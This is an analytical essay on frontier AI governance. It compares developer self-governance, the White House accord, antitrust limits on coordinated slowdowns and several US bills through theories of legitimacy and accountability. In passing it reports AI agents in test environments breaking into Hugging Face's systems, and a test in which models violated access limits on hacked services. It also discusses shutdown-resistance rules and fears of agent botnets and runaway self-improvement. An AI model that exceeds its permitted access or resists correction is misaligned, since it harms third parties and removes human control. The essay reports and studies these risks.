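# Who should set the rules for powerful AI: private companies, governments, or several institutions that check one another

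## What the companies decide, and what legitimacy and accountability mean

Frontier AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and habits that shape how companies build and release frontier models, which are AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Only a few developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and release such models. Legislatures have begun to regulate these companies and outside specialists test some of their models, but most of the rules about what a frontier model will do, and for whom, come from the company that made it. Whether that should continue is partly a technical question about safety. It is also a political question about what gives anyone the right to make rules for other people and to whom the rule-maker must answer, which theorists have long asked about kings, parliaments and trade bodies.

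### Decisions that developers make alone

A developer first decides what to train. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its flagship model GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, which means searching software for security flaws with permission. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that it was the company's fourth cybersecurity model of the year.

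Developers also write down the values a model should follow. On 14 September Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for six weeks of public comment. Under the draft, its models must never resist correction or shutdown, widen their own scope without authorisation, adopt goals nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's published rules for its own models already banned resisting shutdown.

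Companies also have to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its most capable model was not ready for the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, grants that this may have been the responsible choice. She objects that a private firm made such a consequential decision alone, without public deliberation.

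A developer that holds back part of a model must also decide who can use which capabilities. OpenAI reserves Astra's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, a restriction it announced two days before the launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Customers must apply to use GPT-6 Cyber, and Riley notes that Google and Anthropic sort their customers in similar ways. Everyone else is subject to a list of forbidden uses. For example, the general version of Astra refuses to write a working exploit, the code that turns a software flaw into a break-in.

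Developers also decide whether to pause. In July OpenAI discovered that agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) in its test environments had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for others. OpenAI then stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and said it was ready to slow down again if it could not guarantee enough control, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report. At the end of September it pulled the release of another model, GPT-6.1, over security worries, according to Hale (2026) in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

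Several of these choices made a dangerous product harder to misuse. But in each case, the company made the choice under rules it could rewrite.

### Building, judging and stopping

Rosenbacke and colleagues separate the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. OpenAI held all three over Astra. Its engineers built the model, and its staff ran the evaluations and compared the results with thresholds in the company's *Preparedness Framework*, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy. Under the April 2025 edition, OpenAI may not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI leaders oversees the policy and recommends the safeguards.

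Outsiders do some of the checking. Irregular, a security laboratory, tested GPT-6 Cyber and found it broadly comparable to Astra, except on long tasks with many steps, where it did better. OpenAI itself reported that the new model led on most cyber tasks. Irregular's test was a useful correction, but it gave Irregular no power over the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories today, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

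Keeping the three powers together has practical advantages, because the people who built a system know it best and can halt it fastest. But it also means that anyone who might object works for the organisation that wants approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between technical and institutional control, which bears on Microsoft's and Anthropic's shutdown rules. A model's owner has technical control if the model never resists shutdown. Institutional control also requires a person with the information, independence, time and authority to decide whether to shut it down, and a rule addressed to the model cannot provide that person.

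### Two meanings of legitimacy

The usual complaint about this arrangement is that it lacks legitimacy, a word with two meanings that people often confuse. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy in the normative sense as the right to rule, which means issuing rules and penalizing noncompliance or rewarding compliance. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has this right. A survey can measure that belief but not whether it is correct, and a well-liked company may lack a right that an unpopular regulator holds.

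Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules across borders without being states. Their definition fits developers fairly well. A security firm that passes OpenAI's vetting gains tools that its competitors lack, and a programmer whose request triggers a safeguard may have the task stopped. For many terms of service, a company seems to need no mandate, because customers who dislike the terms can leave. That reasoning doesn't cover Hugging Face, which had not agreed to be a target in anyone's test, or people whose hospital or bank runs software that a released model can break into. The more a developer's decisions endanger people who never chose its product, the more those decisions resemble rule over others.

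Buchanan and Keohane argue that a legitimate institution can fall short of justice and still deserve support, because people who disagree about justice need some institutions they can all back. But legitimacy requires more than good rules, because it gives people a reason to comply that does not depend on the merits of each rule. A club member who has agreed to the rules has a reason to follow even the silly ones. If Astra wisely refuses to write an exploit, a user can accept the refusal on its merits. The test of legitimacy is whether the user also has reason to accept a refusal that looks mistaken.

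The traditional source of such a right is authorisation, the act or procedure by which those subject to a power, or their representatives, grant it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces two versions. For John Locke, authority originally belongs to individuals, and a government acquires it only if they consent to the transfer. For Thomas Hobbes, the agreement among people who need protection creates the authority, and even a promise to obey a conqueror is enough. The philosopher Joseph Raz instead argues that a person has authority over others if following that person's directives would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. Expertise can meet this condition, so a developer that understands its model far better than anyone else may have a claim to authority on Raz's account that it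 lacks on Locke's. But the reasons in question are those of the people who must obey, so the developer's expertise does not help justify a rule that serves its own revenue.

### Input, process and output

Political scientists who study the European Union have divided legitimacy into parts, because the EU makes binding rules at some distance from voters. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and from representatives who respond to them, from output legitimacy, which comes from rules that solve problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the process between the two. It depends on how efficient, accountable and transparent decision-making is, and how open it is to groups outside government. She matched input to Abraham Lincoln's government by and of the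 people, matched output to his government for the people, and described throughput as government with the people.

Scholars often assume that good results can make up for limited participation, or that public approval can excuse poor results. According to Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, a good process does not make up for limited participation or poor results, but a bad process can cast doubt on both participation and results.

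Scharpf concluded that the EU had to rely on its results for legitimacy, because Europeans lacked the common identity that would give their votes a shared meaning. Developers with customers in many countries are in a similar position, and their claim to decide rests mainly on results. Those results can be impressive. In an early campaign on the Firefox browser, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity, and Mozilla has fixed many of them. OpenAI also tested whether the model would respect limits on its access, by giving it a hard task surrounded by easily hacked services that it had no permission to touch. Without safety instructions, the model violated those limits in 0.07 per cent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations.

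Those figures measure output and show how far output depends on process. OpenAI designed the test, so an outsider's confidence in the 0.07 per cent depends partly on how well someone else can examine the test. The Firefox result is more credible because Mozilla did the rating. Microsoft's six weeks of public comment belong mostly under process rather than participation in Schmidt's scheme, because they open the drafting to outsiders without giving any citizen or elected representative a vote on the code.

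### Accountability and Bovens's test

Accountability mostly comes after power is used, unlike authorisation, which comes before. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that the word "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions and proposed a narrow definition that an observer can check. An actor must be obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which is the person or body that hears the account. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

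Transparency fails this test because a company can publish a document without any particular body having the task of examining it. Consultation also fails because it gathers views before a decision but doesn't make anyone answer for the result. The test is otherwise broad. The forum may be a journalist, a court or a parliament, and the obligation may be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. Consequences range from a fine to a ruined reputation, and they may come from somewhere other than the forum, as when an ombudsman reports and a parliament acts. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because without that possibility the forum receives information but holds nobody to account.

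OpenAI's release of Astra is a fair test of the definition because the company explained its decisions more than once. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It slowed work on the model and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began the release and published its *Safety overview* (2026), which described stronger protections against misuse.

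There was an actor and an explanation, but only a weak duty to explain. OpenAI said it made the August announcement because it believes in transparency, and a company that explains itself voluntarily can stop doing so. Legislation has begun to require some disclosure from frontier developers, but having to file a safety document is less demanding than having to defend the decision to release a model.

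The clearest forum was the press. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, briefed reporters on 1 September. By Bovens's generous standard, this counts as informal account-giving. The reporters could ask questions and pass judgment. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, noted in the headline that the company had released the model anyway. But the reporters had no right to inspect the evidence behind the answers.

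The United States government may have been a second forum. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give officials up to 30 days of early access to certain models. Stanger notes that the benchmarking is classified and that the detailed framework will not be published. If officials examined Astra under the scheme, the public cannot know what they asked or concluded.

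Consequences are the weakest part of OpenAI's accountability for Astra. OpenAI risked bad publicity and lost customers, and it might face lawsuits if the model caused harm. There is no sign that any outside body could have found the release premature and required OpenAI to delay, restrict or correct it. What remains is a record of who decided and why, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call answerability. Answerability becomes accountability when the explanation can lead to correction or sanction. Full accountability is therefore a duty to explain one's decisions to a body that can judge them and impose consequences. For Astra, that duty was largely voluntary, and OpenAI itself had power over the outcome.

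### Five views on who should decide

Defenders of self-governance would let developers write and enforce their own rules, under pledges such as the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Others would give final authority to elected governments. A third group holds that the people AI affects must take part in making the rules. Abiri (2026) supports this view in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, arguing that private rules lack public authorship however well they work. Advocates of polycentric governance, in which several centres of authority make rules and none commands all the others, would divide oversight among governments, independent auditors, industry and civil society. Others would have the state license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers and their systems.

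## The view that developers should set the rules themselves

Defenders of self-governance argue that developers are better able than anyone else to spot a danger in a model and act on it, which in Scharpf's terms is a claim to output legitimacy. They rarely claim that developers have a right to rule anyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the fullest case for self-governance in a series of essays in 2026, although he also wants laws.

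### Knowledge, speed and reach

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what it is doing, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. This work happens inside the company, and legislators see little of it. Even insiders can misjudge which precautions will matter. In *When Power Writes the Rules*, the blogger deepbitcheesebrew quotes Amodei's admission that requirements of very little importance end up consuming 95 per cent of Anthropic's compliance efforts, and reads it as a candid remark about the company's own voluntary rules. If that reading is right, such rules need frequent revision, and a company can rewrite a policy in days.

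Parliaments make rules more slowly than developers do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. When Semafor asked Senator Maria Cantwell whether Congress could pass an AI law in 2026, she replied, "It's June," which suggests she doubted there was enough time (*AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*).

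A developer can also stop training a model, or stop serving one from its own computers, without waiting for an order, as OpenAI did when it suspended some training after the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator would have to work through the company. This is a good reason for developers to keep the power to stop, but it doesn't rule out letting others make them use it. Developers also lose this advantage once they have published a model for others to run.

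A developer can apply one policy to customers everywhere, while a national law mostly stops at the border. This advantage is limited, because no company can bind a rival in another country. Amodei himself leaves agreement with authoritarian states to governments.

A government may also decline to make rules, in which case the companies' own may be the only ones available. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that President Trump dismissed the companies' safety concerns as a hoax while they planned an industry standards body. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told employees that they would have to create such a body without relying on the US government to lead.

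### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that developers use these powers to slow themselves down. It argued that companies were improving their models faster than they could make them safe. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that developers had begun using AI to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face attack. It did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He based this estimate on judgement rather than calculation.

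Amodei still thinks the early calls for a pause, in 2023, made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their faults would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. Current models do have faults worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, or getting models to behave as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong.

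His plan has three steps and does not halt training. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists with employee-like access, to check whether it follows its own safety practices. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Anthropic committed to this at once and that Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Only the first step is self-governance in the strict sense, because a company can let outsiders in without anyone's permission.

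### Self-governance for now, or for good

Amodei wants legal regulation as well as self-governance by companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile article, quotes him as saying that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective way to slow down, because it would cover companies unwilling to cooperate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that voluntary standards were to run in parallel because laws take time. By November he had outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic voluntarily took some first steps towards following that outline.

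Altman has also asked for legislation. In June he lobbied Congress for federal oversight, including mandatory review of models, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". Altman's plan for an industry body suggests that he would let companies make their own arrangements before those institutions act.

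Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, seemed content with the White House accord of 29 September. His statement called it "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in each company's technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, and did not ask for a law to follow. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, showed the clearest satisfaction with self-governance, though he spoke from outside the industry. He announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, observed that he treated the accord as mission accomplished. Amodei also signed the accord, but told reporters it was only "a start".

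Temporary self-governance can be hard to distinguish from the lasting kind, because a company that adopts a rule and then offers it to Congress as a model has a large part in writing the law. Anthropic did something close to this when it gave a draft bill to a small number of congressional offices, and a version leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, explained that the company wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, which would move the final decision outside the company. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and the blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the proposed federal standard was too weak to justify this.

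### The White House accord

The American government responded to the summer's incidents with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on companies to govern themselves. Trump signed the one-page document with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text, which begins with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The signatories also commit to "four layers of controls and audits".

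The bottom layer consists of controls on the models. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face. In the next layer, an internal team checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any faults. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. At the top, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the staff who run the controls, the internal team and the external assessor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

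The company appoints the internal team, picks its auditor as a partner and designates the committee. The reports go to the committee, and the accord names no other reader. Under Bovens's definition the committee could count as a forum, since it can question managers and is supposed to make sure repairs happen. But its members are directors of the company they are judging, so much depends on how boards behave when safety becomes expensive.

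No regulator backs up the committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards, which means they also set the criteria by which their auditors will judge them. A signatory that skips a layer faces no penalty, and Trump could describe the accord only as "morally binding". The companies said the four layers would give the public confidence, but they did not accept a duty to publish what the auditors find. A hospital worried about a new model's hacking abilities would have to trust that any bad news had reached the committee and that the committee had acted.

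The accord still has some value because six companies have publicly promised to hire outside auditors, and a journalist can ask each of them who the auditor is. The signatories also wrote that it "may make sense to codify" the steps in law, so people who see self-governance as temporary can support the accord too.

### Permission to slow down together

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Amodei's plan for coordination would, but American competition law is an obstacle to it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements by weighing their benefits and harms, an approach known as the rule of reason, but treat others as illegal per se, whatever their purpose. The legal publication Lawfare warns that a coordinated pause would be illegal per se if a court considered it a restriction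 of output. Existing statutory protections for joint research help only partly, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver, which Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes as permission for competing laboratories to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. Lehane, who saw no need for a waiver, then disclosed that OpenAI had been talking with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a broad agreement to slow down.

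Four consumers disagreed and sued on 18 September. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Almost all their evidence comes from public statements, and they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The statements may not amount to an agreement. Musk's reply to the essay was three words long, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman fully endorsed the plan.

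How much antitrust protection the companies need depends on what they want to do together. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Sharing such information is a much smaller step than agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a more demanding scheme, described in Lawfare. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses further work on that model, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting set safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Another Lawfare article suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce that risk without new legislation by announcing that they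 will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

The request had drawn opposition by October. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, and that the administration called this "moat-digging", which implied that they wanted to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. A post from Anthropic's side, archived by the newsletter The Code, responds that the company tries to design proposals that burden frontier developers and spare smaller rivals, and cites a California law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. This is a reasonable defence of the legislation Anthropic has supported, but a weaker defence of a private pact, because the pact's members would decide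 for themselves whom to burden.

A joint slowdown also makes the companies' authority harder to justify. The best reason to think a developer needs no mandate is that customers can go elsewhere if it slows down, but they lose that choice if all the leading companies slow down together. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so patients would have a stake in the agreed speed, yet nobody would have consulted them. An exemption passed by Congress would give the companies some authorisation from elected representatives, but it would also stop customers from challenging the agreement in court. Unless Congress said who must approve the limits and who could lift them, the companies would gain authority without having to answer for its use. A slower pace would give society time to deliberate, as Amodei argues, but the companies would decide how much time.

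### A judge in its own case

Under self-governance, a company decides whether its own product is safe enough to sell. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He adds that Anthropic is winning this race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and has boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says Amodei is very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale. Basu recounts that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could make confident safety decisions, though the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors.

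The objection applies even if everyone is honest, because safety tests often give ambiguous results, and people who stand to lose customers by waiting have a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation.

Defenders reply that reputation, staff and liability restrain developers even without a regulator. Amodei calls the first two a "Race to the Top". He reports that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is relying on his own experience as an employer, though the mechanism is plausible where companies compete hard for the same few people. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but suspects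 that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. A larger difficulty, which Amodei concedes, is that the race works best for a company in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Damage to a company's reputation also depends on outsiders finding out what it did, and the accord lets a company keep its audit reports private. Liability covers more, because a court can order a company to hand over documents and pay for harm. But courts usually act after the damage is done, and a botnet on the scale Amodei fears might cost more than a developer could pay. Liability also depends on judges and legislatures, so a company restrained by it is no longer governing itself alone.

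Staff can object before a release, and they are hard to replace. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

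## The view that elected government should hold the authority

The employees who signed that letter wanted their government to act, and so do many people outside the industry. On 16 September 2026, groups ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. In their letter, available from one signatory, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked that any federal law let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They welcomed the companies' voluntary promises but said these go only as far as the companies allow.

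### Who may put everyone at risk

Supporters of this view start from risks that people cannot decline. Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If he is roughly right, a developer that trains a more powerful model endangers people everywhere, and its customers cannot consent on their behalf. Forbidding the model could also harm people, such as patients it might have helped to cure. Supporters hold that only a government that voters can remove and courts can bind may choose between those harms.

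Voters give an elected government its authority and can vote it out if they dislike how it governs. Courts protect those who lost the election, including the companies, by requiring officials to show that the law allows their actions. An AI developer's board offers outsiders neither protection. This argument does not require officials to understand AI better than engineers do, because a government can regulate clumsily and still have the right to regulate. People who judge an arrangement mainly by its results will find this hard to accept.

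The word "everyone" is a problem for the argument, because American voters can vote out members of Congress but a hospital patient in Nairobi cannot. Other governments can set conditions for selling a model in their own markets, but they cannot stop a company from training one in California. An American election authorises, at most, rules for American companies, and foreigners have to rely on treaties or American goodwill.

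On this view, an elected government may also leave the companies alone, as Trump did when he signed the accord, provided it acts within the law. But Congress is elected too, and Democrats won both houses in the November midterms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The podcast host Rob Wiblin is more cautious in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ranking AI perhaps fourth or fifth among the causes of the result. The vote gave Congress the authority to legislate on AI without settling what the law should say.

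### Khan's case for enforcing existing law

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, responded to Amodei's proposals and the White House accord in a newspaper essay, arguing that existing law already applies to AI companies. Product liability law covers dangerous or defective goods, and tort law, which deals with wrongs between private parties, forbids companies to act negligently or recklessly. Consumer protection law can apply to a business that injures people by failing to take adequate precautions. Plaintiffs have brought many such cases against AI companies, and several judges have found them viable at the initial stage. State attorneys general can also sue, and executives can be personally liable. Khan wants enforcers to use these powers immediately in response to the attack on Hugging Face.

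This part of her case is attractive because it needs no new vote in Congress. The rules already have public authority because earlier legislatures and courts made them. A court is also a strong forum in Bovens's sense. But a developer may not learn which precautions are adequate until a jury decides that it took too few.

Khan therefore also wants new legislation. She asks lawmakers to consider mandatory testing of advanced systems, "truly independent supervision" and breaking up the largest AI companies. She worries that a dominant company may control a critical technology along with its inputs and distribution, which creates conflicts of interest. Breaking up companies could worsen the race that Amodei fears if it produced more developers competing at the frontier. Separating a developer from its chip or cloud business would not have that effect, and it fits her reasoning better.

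She describes Amodei as proposing that companies police themselves, which leaves out the legislation he has asked for. Her objection applies better to the accord. She also acknowledges problems in the institutions she wants to rely on, saying that money has distorted Congress, judges are lenient toward corporate lawbreaking, and Trump's administration has stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests. By her account, then, democratic control of AI depends partly on repairing American democracy.

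### Kornbluh's plan for a reluctant government

Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD who later ran the National AI Office, shares that distrust and designs her plan around it. In *Democracy should have the keys* (Kornbluh, 2026), she asks who holds power in an AI economy and who they answer to. She thinks technology companies have repeatedly escaped old duties by claiming to be something new, as when Uber said it did not employ drivers.

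Congress often passes a broad law and leaves an expert agency to interpret it. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, argues that this method was already failing before the Supreme Court weakened it. The Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will and has told judges to stop deferring to the agencies' reading of the law. She would therefore write specific duties into the statute. Developers might have to report safety incidents, check who their customers are, as banks do, and prove that their shutdown mechanisms work. They would also have to prove that a model meets safety standards, and independent testers would verify the proof.

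Kornbluh still wants an expert agency, with a clear safety mandate and its own source of funding. If the agency missed a deadline, default rules in the statute would take effect, as Congress arranged for hazardous waste. Citizens could sue to enforce the law, as they can under environmental statutes, and state attorneys general could enforce federal requirements, as they do for children's online privacy.

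These provisions would make it harder for a president who disliked the law to leave it unused. But detailed duties can become obsolete, and Congress would have more trouble replacing them than an agency would. That is a real problem if Amodei is right that people struggle to tell in advance which precautions matter. Kornbluh would partly address it by having the statute impose a duty to meet standards, which technical and national security agencies would set by a deadline.

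### The federal proposals of autumn 2026

By early December Congress was considering several plans, and AP found no clear consensus on which ideas might end up in a final law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act. A fifth plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), matches the one Kornbluh attributes to Senator Mark Kelly.

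| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| Hazard-level framework (Kelly) | Federal standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies | Federal examiners inside the companies | It names nobody |
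| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each release |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | The Commerce Department, with defence and intelligence officials | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The government, if the developer ignores the NSA's recommendations |

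Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three they compare. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs argued that no industry gets to police itself. Under the discussion draft, evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally and again before release. Testing before internal use matters because a company can lose control of a model it has never sold. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, roughly the position Hugging Face was in.

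The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities and require them to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. They object mainly that most of the measures would take 18 months to come into force, while the Secretary's emergency power would apply almost at once. For more than a year, the Secretary could therefore halt a model without the standards and test results that would help others judge whether the order was justified.

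Kelly's framework borrows from how the government handles nuclear material and dangerous germs. The Energy Department sorts nuclear hazards into categories, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Agencies would have six months to publish similar levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would check the levels against real incidents. Examiners with full access to facilities and models would test whether a developer's safeguards matched the hazard, but would have no say over content moderation or business decisions. The plan is weaker on what happens after a failed examination. It proposes penalties for companies that conceal serious risks in defence AI, but an honest developer with poor safeguards could apparently keep operating unless a later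 bill gave someone the power to stop it.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug regulation, because it would require a licence before release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that society already refuses to let drug companies evaluate their own risks and should treat AI developers the same way. The comparison supports outside testing, but a drug trial tests one product for a particular condition, while people can use a general AI model in ways no tester thought of. A licence for release also does little about accidents during development. Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect for Kansas, prefers a regulator modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which would be better suited to dangers inside a developer's facilities. The comparison with nuclear reactors is also limited, because a thief can copy an AI model and use it elsewhere.

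Private organizations would do much of the testing under the MONITOR and FRONTIER acts. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a tester that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or deployment, according to FAI, a think tank. In its proposals for a federal law, ARI argues that the government should do the testing at first because no independent market in private assurance exists yet. It also argues that the government should always keep the authority to act when private testers fail.

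Representative Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic sponsor of the American AI Security Act, thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His bill gives the NSA 30 days for this review, with a possible 30 more, and lets the developer release its model if the government doesn't finish in time. Kornbluh, by contrast, would have default rules take effect against the companies when an agency missed its deadline.

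The AI Kill Switch Act deals mainly with stopping AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

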